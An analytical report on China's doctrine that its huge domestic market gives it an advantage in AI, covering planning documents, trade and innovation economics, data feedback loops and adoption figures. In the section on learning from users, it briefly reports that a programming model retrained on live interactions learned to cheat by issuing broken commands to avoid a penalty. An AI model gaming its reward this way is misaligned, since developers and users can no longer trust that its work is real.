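# China's "super-large market" doctrine and its claimed advantage in artificial intelligence

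## What Chinese planning documents claim, 2017 to 2026

China's leaders hold that the size of the country's domestic market is itself a source of economic strength, which they call the super-large market advantage (超大规模市场优势). They argue that with more than 1.4 billion people to sell to, Chinese firms can spread their costs over more customers, foreign companies have a reason to come, and the economy can keep going when exports falter. Officials also argue that China has an unusually wide range of places to use artificial intelligence (AI), and that the technology improves with use.

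Officials call such places application scenarios (应用场景), meaning concrete settings, such as a mine, a hospital or a port, where people test a new technology and then use it. *把场景优势转化为创新澎湃动能* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, defines a scenario as a place to check a product along with the infrastructure, business model and rules around it. For example, a trial of a driverless truck in a container port would test the truck and also help establish who pays for it and which regulations have to change.

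Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to build and run AI models. Training is building a model by feeding it large amounts of data and adjusting it until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Training takes a great deal of compute before the model has any users, whereas the compute for inference grows with every request. This matters for a doctrine about market size because a large market supplies requests, and perhaps money to pay for the answers, but not chips.

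### How much weight each kind of document carries

Officials have made these arguments in documents that differ widely in authority. The five-year plan, which sets national priorities, ranks highest. The Communist Party's Central Committee issues recommendations, the government drafts an outline from them, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, approves it. The 15th plan covers 2026 to 2030. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* gives the plan's table of twenty headline indicators in English. Grain capacity, carbon intensity and years of schooling are "binding", while growth, research spending and the digital economy's share of output are "anticipatory", a weaker commitment. None of the twenty indicators measures the use of AI.

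The State Council, China's cabinet, issues "opinions" (意见) that instruct provincial governments and ministries on what to pursue. These are orders within the administration, not laws. The State Council's General Office and individual ministries issue similar guidelines that carry less authority.

At a Politburo study session, the Party's top leaders listen to a lecture by an outside expert, and Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, then gives a speech. State media publish a summary. According to a translator's note to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), sessions take place roughly once every six weeks, each on a single policy issue. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018) quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, who lists their purposes as signalling to lower officials, building consensus among leaders, easing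 implementation and polishing the leaders' image. Study sessions produce no orders, so local officials learn from them what the leadership cares about but learn what they are expected to do from State Council opinions.

### Data and demand in AI policy, 2017 to 2022

The AI side of the argument goes back at least to July 2017, when the State Council released the plan translated in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). After surveying Chinese progress in speech and image recognition, the plan says that China's growing technical capability and massive data resources, combined with "huge demand for applications" and an open market, form its "unique advantage" in AI. The passage discusses demand for uses of AI but makes no argument about population or the size of the economy.

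The State Council wanted China's core AI industry to be worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, by which time China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation. The paragraph after the "unique advantage" claim lists what China lacked: major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, key equipment, high-end chips, software, and enough first-rate researchers. The State Council expected that using AI would help fill some of these gaps. Its plan describes technology supply and market demand evolving together, and demonstration projects through which engineers would improve their systems.

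Xi took up the same theme on 31 October 2018, at the Politburo's first study session on AI. He told his colleagues to exploit China's "vast quantities of data and its huge scale for market application", and to let demand guide science and technology. This came in a passage on putting science to use, after he had called for original research, breakthroughs in theory, and core technologies to be "firmly grasped in our own hands".

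Neither text explained how a large number of possible uses would lead to better AI. Six ministries tried to in July 2022, in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Accelerating Scenario Innovation*. In their account, a city government, hospital or large firm publishes a list of problems it would like AI to solve, and AI companies compete or team up to solve them. Trials expose faults, the companies improve the product, and a version that works becomes a model for others to copy. The ministries wanted local governments to move from "providing policies" and "providing projects" to "providing opportunities", which meant giving young companies a real setting to work in. Their examples include container transport in ports, the reading of medical scans and rubber tapping.

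In 2022 the ministries complained of poor understanding of the idea, inadequate design of major scenarios and "limited openness of scenario opportunities". The last complaint matters for the doctrine because, by the ministries' own account, a country with thousands of mines and hospitals gains no advantage from them until some let AI start-ups in.

### The market in economic policy, 2018 to 2022

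The broader claim about market size developed in a different part of the government and for different reasons. At the Central Economic Work Conference of December 2018, the annual meeting that sets economic policy, Xi called for building a "strong domestic market" (强大国内市场). The head of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, explained the call soon afterwards in an article on Kankanews, a Shanghai news site. He cited China's population, which was larger than that of all developed economies combined, and its 2018 retail sales of more than 38 trillion yuan. He also wanted firms to use innovation and scale effects to build new competitive advantages.

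Much of the market he described did not exist yet. He counted the roughly fourfold gap in income between the richest and poorest provinces as room for growth, since poorer provinces would buy more as they caught up. He also wrote that many key technologies, high-end machines and core components still came from abroad, and that fewer than 30 per cent of larger manufacturers did any research and development. From this he concluded that investment demand would be enormous, since a gap, in his phrase, is an opportunity. The reasoning has some basis, because a country that needs chips is a market for them, but it counts every weakness as market potential.

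The pandemic gave the idea more urgency. By his own account, Xi proposed a "new development dynamic" on 10 April 2020, meaning an economy that rests mainly on domestic production and sales while still trading abroad. He gives the date in *Understanding the New Development Stage, Applying the New Development Philosophy* (Xi 2021), the long version of a speech to provincial and ministerial officials on 11 January 2021. In it he also listed thirteen economic ideas that the Party had put forward since 2012. The new development dynamic is twelfth, and the size of the market has no entry of its own.

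It has a prominent place later in the speech, in the part published as Xi (2021), *Move Faster to Create a New Development Dynamic*. Xi recalled visiting Zhejiang, a coastal manufacturing province, where companies had stopped work because they could not bring in materials or ship goods. He concluded that an economy can survive such shocks if its internal flows keep moving. He then said, in a sentence officials have repeated since, "In today's world, markets are the scarcest resource." China's market is therefore a "huge advantage". If every exporting country is short of buyers, a country with buyers has something the others need, and Xi expected a strong home economy to attract goods, capital and talent from abroad.

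In the same speech, Xi said that expanding demand did not mean a flood of stimulus, and he criticised officials who had gone back to blind lending. He also criticised those who built up their local market and neglected the policy of a unified national market, which aims to remove barriers between provinces so that firms can sell across the country. He defined the essence of the strategy as a high level of self-reliance, to be reached through home-grown innovation, and did not mention AI in this passage.

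After the Party Congress of October 2022, the state broadcaster CGTN published *What is China's 'huge advantage'?* as part of a series explaining the report that the congress adopted. CGTN answered the question in the title by reprinting the January 2021 passage almost word for word. By then the passage had become the standard statement of the doctrine. The origin of the exact phrase 超大规模市场优势 is less clear. The planning chief did not use it in his article on the strong domestic market, and none of these texts shows who used it first.

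### How the two arguments came together

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025. This time Xi listed four strengths: abundant data, a complete industrial system, broad application scenarios and "huge market potential", as translated in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. Application scenarios and market size appear together in statements specifically about AI less often than one might expect.

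Four months later, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), dated 21 August, turned the priority into a programme, the AI+ initiative. The initiative is meant to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government, and also covers international cooperation. Under its targets, the "application penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminals, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) and similar products should pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

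The State Council did not specify whether the percentages in its targets refer to people, firms or devices, or how much use is enough to count. A person who asks a phone assistant for the weather and a factory that has rebuilt its production line around AI could both fall under "application". China could meet such targets without much effect on productivity, so the figures are best read as a measure of how fast the leadership wants AI to spread.

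The opinion opens with a list of national advantages: data, the industrial system and scenarios, followed by an "etc." It does not name market potential, the fourth item in Xi's April list. Market size reappeared in November 2025, in a guideline from the State Council's General Office on opening up scenarios for new technologies and products. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guideline to accelerate creation of scenarios for new tech, products* (2025), officials are to make full use of "China's super-large market and diverse application scenarios". The guideline covers 22 fields and sets out a path from technical breakthrough to scenario testing, industrial use and the upgrading of whole systems. It is the clearest official pairing of the two ideas, though it concerns new technology in general and AI is only part of that.

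The 15th Five-Year Plan, of March 2026, again treats market size and AI separately. Its opening chapter lists an "enormous market" among the country's strengths, and its objective on growth promises to make more of the "supersized market" in the same sentence as the unified national market. The part on digital development and AI repeats the list of advantages from August 2025: data, industry and scenarios. This separation may partly reflect the habits of different drafting teams. Still, the plan, which is the most authoritative text of the series, makes the narrower argument that China has data, factories and many places to use AI, and that it should "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". It does not argue that China will do well in AI because its market is large.

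Xi returned to the subject twice in the second half of 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (2026), his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, he discussed scenario-based application and the AI+ initiative, and valued China's core "smart economy" industries at no less than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council had set the same sum in 2017 as its goal for 2030, but it is unclear whether the 2017 plan's "core AI industry" and the speech's "smart economy" cover the same firms.

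In November, Xi introduced a new phrase in a speech to company leaders at the Shenzhen business summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific* (2026) calls China a "super-large innovation testing ground" (超大规模创新试验场) where frontier technologies are tested in real settings and improve with each round. *学习手记丨“超大规模创新试验场”里的新机遇* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, centres on this phrase. It also gives the economic reasoning, which is that China's factories, roads and consumers let a new technology reach scale quickly, and scale spreads out the cost of trial and error. The commentary includes an undated remark in which Xi links the super-large market advantage to "rich application scenarios" and calls for using both to produce world-class companies and leading technologies.

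The planning agency has begun to specify which AI scenarios take priority. Wang Ruomeng, an official there, described the approach for 2026 to 2030 in Economic Information Daily's *从“用得上”到“用得好” “人工智能+”加速规模化落地* (2026). The agency plans to work on three levels at once. For whole industries, the state is to coordinate the supply of compute, models and data. It is also to write general rules, including a guide that classifies scenarios. Among individual scenarios, dangerous, dirty or tedious work has priority, such as mining, work at heights and disaster rescue. Human labour is costly or dangerous in these settings, so AI may pay for itself there even if it is not the best in the world.

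### What the same documents concede

The officials who claim these advantages have also been open about weaknesses, which have not changed much since 2017. That year the State Council listed basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and software among them. In April 2025 Xi again acknowledged shortcomings in basic theory and key core technologies, and named high-end chips and basic software as the technologies to conquer. (This admission appears in the Chinese text that CSIS prints beside its translation, but is missing from the other English version, which has a translator's note on study sessions.) The 2026 plan lists integrated circuits first among the technologies that are to receive "unconventional measures".

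The concession on demand is newer and bears directly on the market claim. A few lines after mentioning the "enormous market", the 15th plan states that "effective demand is sluggish" and describes an acute mismatch between strong supply and weak demand. Effective demand is what buyers are able and willing to pay for. The plan also reports blockages in the domestic economy, and a later chapter has measures against local protectionism and the splitting of the market between provinces. A market can be enormous and still buy too little, but firms recover their costs from sales, not population. A company that cannot easily sell in other provinces also has fewer potential customers than China's population of 1.4 billion suggests.

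### Substitute or complement

Every major text on AI calls for China both to use its scale and to fix its weakness in core technology, and the second call is usually more forceful in the speeches. The documents therefore do not support reading the doctrine as a plan to win with the market instead of catching up in chips. Xi said in April 2025 that China must achieve breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to gain an advantage in AI, and he did not suggest that its market could replace them.

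The plans to expand compute also suggest that officials don't believe plentiful uses for AI can make up for scarce compute. In their 2022 opinions, the ministries treat compute as a resource that application scenarios consume, and ask local governments to make it cheaper for AI companies through shared facilities and vouchers. The AI+ opinion has a section on AI chips and very large computing clusters. The five-year plan adds high-performance AI chips, advanced manufacturing processes and high-density memory, along with a national system for matching the supply of compute to demand.

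The documents do argue that use can help to fix the weakness. The State Council wrote in 2025 that new demand from applications should spur scientific breakthroughs. The 2026 plan refers to "driving breakthroughs with practical applications", and calls for more government purchasing of home-grown products and better support for the first users of new equipment. For chips, this would mean that a Chinese designer with a poor first product still finds customers at home, learns from their complaints, and earns enough to make a better second one. This is a familiar argument for protecting a young industry. Such protection takes years to succeed, if it does, and depends on customers who are willing, or obliged, to put up with the poor first product.

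### Three claims to test

Officials tend to present the doctrine as a single thought, but it contains three claims that could be true or false separately:

- China has the market and the scenarios.
- The market and the scenarios make Chinese AI better, or make it cheaper.
- The market and the scenarios can offset weakness in chips and basic research.

Officials' most direct claim is that China has the market and the scenarios. It is also the claim they have qualified the most, complaining about closed scenarios in 2022 and sluggish demand in 2026. A test of the claim should look at paying customers and actual use, not the number of inhabitants or mines.

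The claim that these things improve AI or lower its cost rests on the mechanisms described in the ministries' opinions and the Xinhua commentary: repeated trials, faster improvement, and costs spread over more units. The official texts assert these effects for AI but provide no measurements of them. Xinhua cites unnamed foreign media as saying that Chinese carmakers get from design to testing in a half or even a third of the time their foreign rivals need, but that comparison concerns cars rather than language models, and the carmakers' speed could have causes other than the size of the market.

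The claim that market size offsets China's weakness has the least support in the official documents, none of which states it outright. It is inferred from texts that describe a "unique advantage" in one paragraph and missing chips in the next, and from the hope that applications will lead to breakthroughs. Even if that hope is right and China might overcome the weakness over time, it doesn't follow that China can do without the chips in the meantime.

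## What economics says about the advantage of a large market

Economists have argued since the eighteenth century that a large market can make an industry more productive. In the classic version, from *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that workers produce more when each specialises in a narrow task, but a specialist needs enough customers to stay busy, so the extent of the market limits specialisation. *市场规模优势研究* (Ouyang, Yuan and Tang, 2023), a Chinese review of research on market size, quotes the passage in which Smith ties the extent of the market to the power to exchange. A large population therefore adds to a producer's market only to the extent that its people can trade with that producer.

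### Fixed costs and paying customers

AI fits a later version of the argument, which rests on fixed costs. A developer pays once to build a model, whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If F is the fixed cost, q the quantity sold and c the cost of one more unit, then:

average cost = F/q + c

Higher sales spread the fixed cost over more users, but each further increase lowers the cost per user by less. If an AI model cost $3 billion to build, that would be $30 per user with 100 million users and $15 with 200 million. Adding 100 million users to 1 billion would lower the cost per user by only 27 cents.

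A low average cost does not guarantee a profit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two firms each spend $3 billion building a model. The first has a billion users who each bring in $2 a year, and the second has 300 million who each bring in $20. The first firm spends less per user on building the model, $3 against $10, but it takes in only $2 billion a year while the second takes in $6 billion. Even before paying to serve its users, the first firm would need eighteen months to recover the building cost, compared with six months for the second, and by then a rival may have released a better model.

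The market size that matters is the revenue a firm can earn at home and abroad, not the population of its home country. A company from a small country that sells worldwide may have a larger market than one that sells only at home to a billion people who pay little.

### Where an industry settles

A large market might also attract the industry itself. Economists call this the home-market effect, which *Trade Costs and the Home Market Effect* (2016) describes as a country's share of world production of a good rising more than in proportion to its share of world demand. *Scale Economies, Product Differentiation, and the Pattern of Trade* (Krugman, 1980) gives the formal argument. Economies of scale give firms a reason to make a product in one place, and transport costs give them a reason to choose the place with the most customers and export from there. Without economies of scale, Krugman notes,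 strong home demand would tend to make a country import the good.

In his simplest case two countries have equal populations and the same technology, but opposite tastes. Let λ be home demand for an industry's products divided by foreign demand for them. Let σ be the demand for a typical imported product as a fraction of the demand for a domestic one, which is lower when transport is expensive. The number of products made at home, divided by the number made abroad, is then:

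(λ − σ) / (1 − σλ)

If home demand is 1.5 times foreign demand and σ is 0.5, the home country makes four times as many products as the foreign country.

In this model, the effect gets stronger as transport gets cheaper, until transport is free and the model no longer determines where firms locate. With σ at 0.6, the home country makes nine times as many products as the other country, and somewhat above that it makes all of them. But cheaper transport also shrinks the disadvantage of locating in the smaller country. By Krugman's equations, if σ is 0.99, a firm that sets up in a country with half the demand sells only about 0.3 per cent less than its rivals in the larger country. Slightly better engineers or easier access to chips, which the model leaves out, would outweigh that difference.

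Software is close to this extreme. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Cursor* that Composer 2.5, a programming model from the American company Cursor, builds on the same open-source checkpoint as Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning that its parameters are public and anyone with the hardware can run it. Such a model needs no factory near its users. According to Ouyang and colleagues, Hanson and Xiang (2004) found in trade data that the home-market effect is stronger in industries with high transport costs and large economies of scale than in industries where both are low.

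The effect should be stronger for AI built into a machine, such as a driverless truck, which is expensive to ship and needs repairs nearby. Laws that keep foreign AI services out of a country also work like a transport cost because they reserve its customers for local firms, but they don't help those firms sell abroad.

### What a market pays people to invent

Demand may also influence what gets invented. This is hard to show because a good product creates its own market, so sales and invention rise together whichever came first. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American population. They worked out which age groups used each category of drug, held those patterns fixed, and calculated how much each category's potential market grew or shrank as the baby boom generation aged. They compared these changes with the new drugs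 the US Food and Drug Administration approved.

Acemoglu and Linn estimate that a 1 per cent larger potential market led to about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs. This large effect is plausible because actual sales also rose by about 4 per cent for each 1 per cent of potential market, so invention grew roughly in line with the money spent. They define market size, loosely, as the number of users times what they are willing to pay, and cite the argument that malaria gets too little research because its sufferers can pay so little.

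This is good evidence that demand steers invention, but it concerns which drugs companies develop, not where the companies are based. A Swiss company can develop a drug for American patients. By the same reasoning, if Chinese mines pay well for AI, developers should make more mining software, but those developers could be foreign unless something kept them out. Drug companies also have patents, which Acemoglu and Linn assume last indefinitely in their model. AI developers have weaker protection from imitators, so they may profit less from a large market. A drug usually treats one condition, but the same language model can serve a mine and a law firm, so any one country's demand has less influence over how developers build it.

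### The data feedback loop

The argument most specific to AI rests on a data feedback loop, in which more users produce more data, the data improve the product, and the better product draws more users. If the loop were strong enough, the country with the most users could pull ahead of rivals with better researchers.

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China, made the best-known case that China's size gives it an advantage in AI in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). As Fortune (2018) summarised it, Lee held that AI had moved from an "Age of Discovery", which rewarded brilliant researchers, to an "Age of Implementation", in which competent engineers with a great deal of data could win. At a forum in September 2018, he compared China's position in data to Saudi Arabia's in oil (Gao and Wu, 2018). In an interview with the McKinsey Global Institute, he pointed to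 two factors besides population, the volume of mobile payments and users' willingness to give up some privacy for convenience.

The value of a data advantage depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's error is proportional to D^−0.1, where D is the amount of data. China has about four times the population of the United States, and four times the data would cut the error by about 13 per cent (4^−0.1 ≈ 0.87). Halving the error would take 1,024 times the data. A 13 per cent cut could still be decisive in a market where every buyer chooses the most accurate product, but a competitor could match it with a modest improvement in method.

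China's advantage in the quantity of data was smaller than it looked. MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019) compared the Chinese messaging app WeChat, which had 1.1 billion users, few of them outside China, with Facebook, which had 2.3 billion worldwide. It also distinguished the quantity of data from its depth, quality, diversity and accessibility. China led in depth, because people's phones recorded their meals, bicycle rides and appointments, and in access to data from public spaces. The United States led in quality and diversity. MacroPolo added that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero program had learned the board game Go by playing against itself. If such methods spread, chips and talented researchers would become more valuable relative to user data.

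The economist Stephen Roach, in whose Yale class Lee had lectured, raised a further objection about language models. He argued that they benefit from the free flow of ideas, which Chinese censorship restricts, and called this a dilemma for the leadership (Roach 2023). Censorship has not proved a serious obstacle, at least in programming, if an American company chose to build on the same base as a Chinese model. But both that choice and Roach's argument count against Lee's original reasoning, because general language models learn mostly from published text, which firms in many countries can collect, and not from records of Chinese shoppers.

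### Government data and facial recognition

The best evidence for a Chinese data advantage comes from *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), which studied Chinese facial recognition companies that won contracts from police and other public security agencies. Such a contract can give a company access to street surveillance video that it could not get elsewhere, and the company can then use the data, or algorithms trained on them, in commercial products.

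The three economists matched 7,837 companies with government contracts and with the official register of new software. They called a contract data-rich if it came from an area with more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it came from an area with fewer. Then they compared companies' software output before and after the first contract. Since both groups had won police work, the comparison helps separate the effect of data from the effects of money, reputation or political connections.

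Three years after the contract, companies with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than the comparison group's output would predict, an increase of 20.2 per cent on their earlier output. They had also released 2.9 more products for government. The two groups had followed similar paths before their contracts, and the result held when Beraja and colleagues controlled for the companies' age, funding and earlier output.

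The finding supports the idea that access to data helps companies create products. It has less to do with the size of the market, because the data came from state cameras rather than customers. The study also counted software releases, so it does not show whether the products recognised faces more accurately. Facial recognition needs very large numbers of a particular kind of image, and the police happened to have them. Much of the value of Chinese data may depend on whether officials share it. Beraja and colleagues quote the premier Li Keqiang as saying in 2019 that government agencies controlled 80 per cent of the country's data.

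### Whether users improve language models

Chatbot conversations contain less to learn from. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 exchanges from a public collection and found that about 82 per cent of users' follow-up messages gave no explicit opinion of the previous answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that learning from the content of users' feedback, as well as whether it was positive or negative, helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) had more success with a method that also draws on each user's past conversations. The method made models better at serving individual users, and feedback from conversations also improved their performance on reasoning tasks.

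*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test, in which Meta repeatedly retrained the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, using conversations with the public. Meta compared each new version with the old one by randomly assigning users to one or the other for a week. Seven of eight versions raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 per cent in the amount of use among those who used them.

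The loop exists, but Meta's experience gives little reason to think that it strengthens as the number of users grows. The company had more conversations than it could use and trained on a selection. It found users' behaviour noisy and relied mainly on trained annotators' judgements. One version fitted its training signals too closely and reduced the depth of engagement by 2.9 per cent. Engagement also does not measure general ability. A version tuned for conversation before the public launch scored 50.5 per cent on a test of difficult mathematics, against 68.0 per cent for the model it started from.

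Cursor sells to programmers, so its pool of potential users is much smaller, but they give it a clear signal by keeping or deleting the code it writes. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, of Cursor, used data on which suggestions users accepted to train a model. It made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Cursor says it later began producing a new version of its Composer model about every five hours by training on live user interactions. According to a summary by daily.dev, users then kept the model's edits 2.28 per cent more often and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned to cheat, for instance by issuing broken commands to avoid a penalty.

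Poor feedback can make a model worse. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models work for simulated users by day and retrained them each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. The more failures those attempts included, the worse the model ended up, with a correlation of −0.81 across 97 runs. In one setting, users could not see whether the model had completed their task, and 80 per cent of the attempts it learned from were failures that users had thanked it for. Adding more users who gave the same kind of feedback would not have solved the problem.

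These results suggest that user data improve the particular product that collects them, and that speed and clear signals matter more than a very large population. The benefit also goes to the company that runs the model. When programmers use Composer, Cursor, not Moonshot, sees what they keep and delete.

### One market or many

Chinese economists have examined the conditions for a market-size advantage more closely than the official slogans might suggest. Ouyang and colleagues think the advantage is real, with benefits that include stronger incentives to innovate and more specialised suppliers, but they also describe how economists had to weaken the theory. Early growth models implied that a country with more people would produce more ideas, so its economy would grow faster. But between 1950 and 1987, the number of American researchers rose from 200,000 to 1 million while productivity growth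 stayed roughly steady. In some later models, a larger population raises the level of income but not its long-run growth rate.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge a problem with even that weaker prediction, which is that large countries are not generally richer than small ones. They think the key to reconciling theory with fact is how a market's boundaries are defined, since a small country open to trade may belong to a very large market, while a large country may consist of many small ones. They also cite research by Yi Xianzhong and co-authors, which found that a bigger home market widened the range of exports where institutions were above a certain quality and narrowed it where they were below.

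Competition is another condition, because a large market can make AI cheaper through scale only if some developers win customers from the others. *市场规模促进竞争效应研究进展* (Niu 2024) reviews three ways in which a larger market can intensify competition: weak firms close, sales move to stronger firms, and firms improve. The closures matter for costs because they let the surviving firms grow. In Krugman's model, a larger country has more firms making more products, but each firm is no bigger than before, so average cost does not fall. Krugman thought that firms probably do grow in the normal case, but he left this out to keep the mathematics simple.

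Provincial governments can fragment the national market by protecting local companies, which pay local taxes and employ local people. Economists have long disagreed about how far they have done so. In 1999 Barry Naughton judged that China's internal market was becoming more integrated, and a year later Alwyn Young argued that reform was breaking it up. Ouyang and colleagues report both views. They also describe newer research that estimates the barriers from differences in prices between cities, and work that attributes the barriers to relations between levels of government, rivalry between localities and monopolies. Li (2024), in *超大规模市场优势与构建新发展格局*, defends the super-large market advantage but names obstacles to a unified national market as one of three main difficulties. In 2022 the leadership issued an opinion on building a unified market, but according to the 15th plan, China has not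 yet fully achieved one.

The barriers probably matter less for a chatbot, which anyone in China can reach online, than for AI sold to a port, a hospital or a city government. The official case relies on these institutional application scenarios, where a local authority often has a say in who gets the work. The barriers are not absolute, since some of the facial recognition companies that Beraja and colleagues studied won their first police contract outside their home province.

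An integrated market can also fail to reward developers if competition destroys their profits. Once a firm has paid the fixed cost of building its model, it does better to accept any price above c than to lose the customer. If several firms offer similar models, they can push prices so low that none recovers what it spent. Chinese officials call the general problem "involution-style" competition (内卷式竞争). In the invented example above, five firms that shared a billion users equally would have 200 million each and a building cost of $15 a user. That is more than the $10 a user paid by the firm with 300 million users, even though the total market is larger.

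Such a contest should end when the losers close, but subsidies or a protective local government can keep them in business. Meanwhile, their customers pay less than the full cost of the AI they use. This may help the technology spread, but it leaves developers less money for the next model.

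## How widely AI is used in China and what it earns

The planning agency says China leads the world in the speed of AI development and the scale of AI use. Wang Ruomeng, the official who described the agency's priorities for AI scenarios, repeated the claim in People's Daily in December 2026. Officials and state media cite figures for AI use that range from about 10 per cent to more than 80 per cent, depending on what they count.

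### What the official figures count

The planning agency gives the highest figure, an "overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries above 80 per cent, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The industry ministry's figure is much lower. A ministry official said that more than 30 per cent of major manufacturers use AI, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026).

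The ministry counts companies, and its "major" manufacturers include more of them than the word suggests. The official category in Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) is manufacturers "above the designated size", which means those with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million), according to Xinhua's Korean service. As with the AI+ targets, none of these reports gives a minimum amount of AI use for a company to be counted.

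Neither Xinhua nor People's Daily explains what the 80 per cent is a percentage of. People's Daily follows it by saying that 20 industries, including steel, cars and medicine, have built more than 1,000 application scenarios. If Xinhua was also counting industries, its figure is compatible with the ministry's. For example, if some firms in eight out of ten equal-sized industries use AI, then 80 per cent of industries use it, even if only 30 per cent of firms do. Xinhua may have used another basis, such as a survey of the largest firms. The ministry's figure is more useful for judging the size of the market, because the buyers of AI are companies.

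Economic Daily adds some narrower measures, shown here with the others:

| What the figure counts | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI in "key industries" (undefined) | over 80% | late 2026 |
| Business scenarios that use AI in "leading" smart factories | over 70% | third quarter of 2026 |
| People who use generative AI | over 50% | June 2026 |
| "Key scenarios" in larger manufacturers that use AI | 34.2% | first half of 2026 |
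| Larger manufacturers that use any AI | over 30% | third quarter of 2026 |
| Manufacturers that use large models to change how they work | 10.6% | third quarter of 2026 |

The 70 per cent figure applies to very few factories. CCPIT's *China's fast-growing AI market offers insights into digital economy's dynamics* (2026), an article on the website of China's trade promotion council, reports 15 smart factories in the leading class and more than 35,000 in the basic class. The 10.6 per cent figure is the best guide to demand for the newest models, because factories were using older kinds of AI, such as visual inspection, long before chatbots.

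Officials value the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion). The ministry's official gave this figure in December 2026, along with a count of 6,600 companies, but the CCPIT article and Economic Daily both date it to 2025. People's Daily forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent in 2026, and the National Bureau of Statistics' newspaper cites a forecast of more than 1.7 trillion yuan. Economic Daily describes the industry as running from chips and computing clusters to models and applications. If the total adds up company revenues, it counts a chip twice, first when a data centre buys it and again in the price of the data centre's services.

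There is some evidence that AI saves companies money. In 2026, the statistics bureau's team in Hefei, an eastern city with a large speech-recognition industry, surveyed 200 local manufacturers. Of these, 44.0 per cent said AI had reduced their costs, by an average of 7.1 per cent. If the rest saved nothing, the average saving across all 200 was about 3 per cent. The companies estimated these savings themselves, and Hefei spent 2.17 billion yuan on AI policy in five years, so savings elsewhere may be smaller.

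### Comparisons with other countries

China had more than 700 million users of generative AI at the end of June 2026, slightly over half the population. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports this count, which comes from the China Internet Network Information Center, the official body that tracks internet use. According to Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026), 76 per cent of users ask AI questions, 48 per cent use it to process images or video and 38 per cent use it to work on text.

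In June 2025, the same centre counted 515 million users, or 36.5 per cent of the population. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 32.7 per cent of people aged 16 to 74 had used a generative AI tool in the three months before its 2025 survey. On this rough comparison, China was slightly ahead of the EU average but behind Denmark, where the rate was about 48 per cent. The Chinese rate has risen quickly since then. Still, China's lead is clearest in the absolute number of users, which is large even at an ordinary rate of use because the country has 1.4 billion people.

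The available figures suggest that Chinese companies could be somewhat ahead of European ones in using AI, or somewhat behind. Eurostat found that 20 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, and 55 per cent of those with at least 250. China's 30 per cent is for late 2026 and covers only manufacturers, and a manufacturer with sales of 20 million yuan may employ a few dozen people.

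China looks stronger when AI use is measured in tokens, the units developers use to count the text a model reads and writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word. People's Daily puts China's daily use at hundreds of trillions of tokens, and the statistics bureau's newspaper says China ranks first in the world. Yicai Global reports that Chinese models took the top six places in a widely used global ranking of AI use.

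Most of those tokens probably never reach a human reader. Even 200 trillion a day would come to about 285,000 for each of the 700 million users, roughly the length of two long novels. Programs that write code, search documents or call a model repeatedly to finish one task must account for much of the total. Token counts therefore measure how much work the models do, but not how many people benefit or what anyone pays.

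### What a city does when it opens a scenario

Cities have largely followed the method the ministries set out in 2022, which begins with a published list of problems. Each entry typically gives the problem, a contact, and the equipment and data already in place. Suppliers publish a matching list of what they can do, and the city arranges meetings between the two sides.

Under an action plan of May 2026, the south-western municipality of Chongqing aims to create 20 major scenarios a year, hold at least 200 matching events and open at least 2,000 opportunities. It reserves at least 5 per cent of the budget of government investment projects for new scenarios, and encourages buyers to use single-source purchasing where the law allows. In a separate AI plan, it adopts the national target of 90 per cent use of AI devices and agents by 2030.

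Beijing's plan sets fewer targets but puts more pressure on state companies. By 2028, the city wants at least 15 scenarios of national importance, 100 city-level demonstrations and 200 new technologies or products in real use. City-owned companies must publish lists of scenarios every year, and their performance reviews will cover how far they open scenarios and buy new products. The city pays 30 per cent of the budget in advance, up to 10 million yuan, for projects that pass a review.

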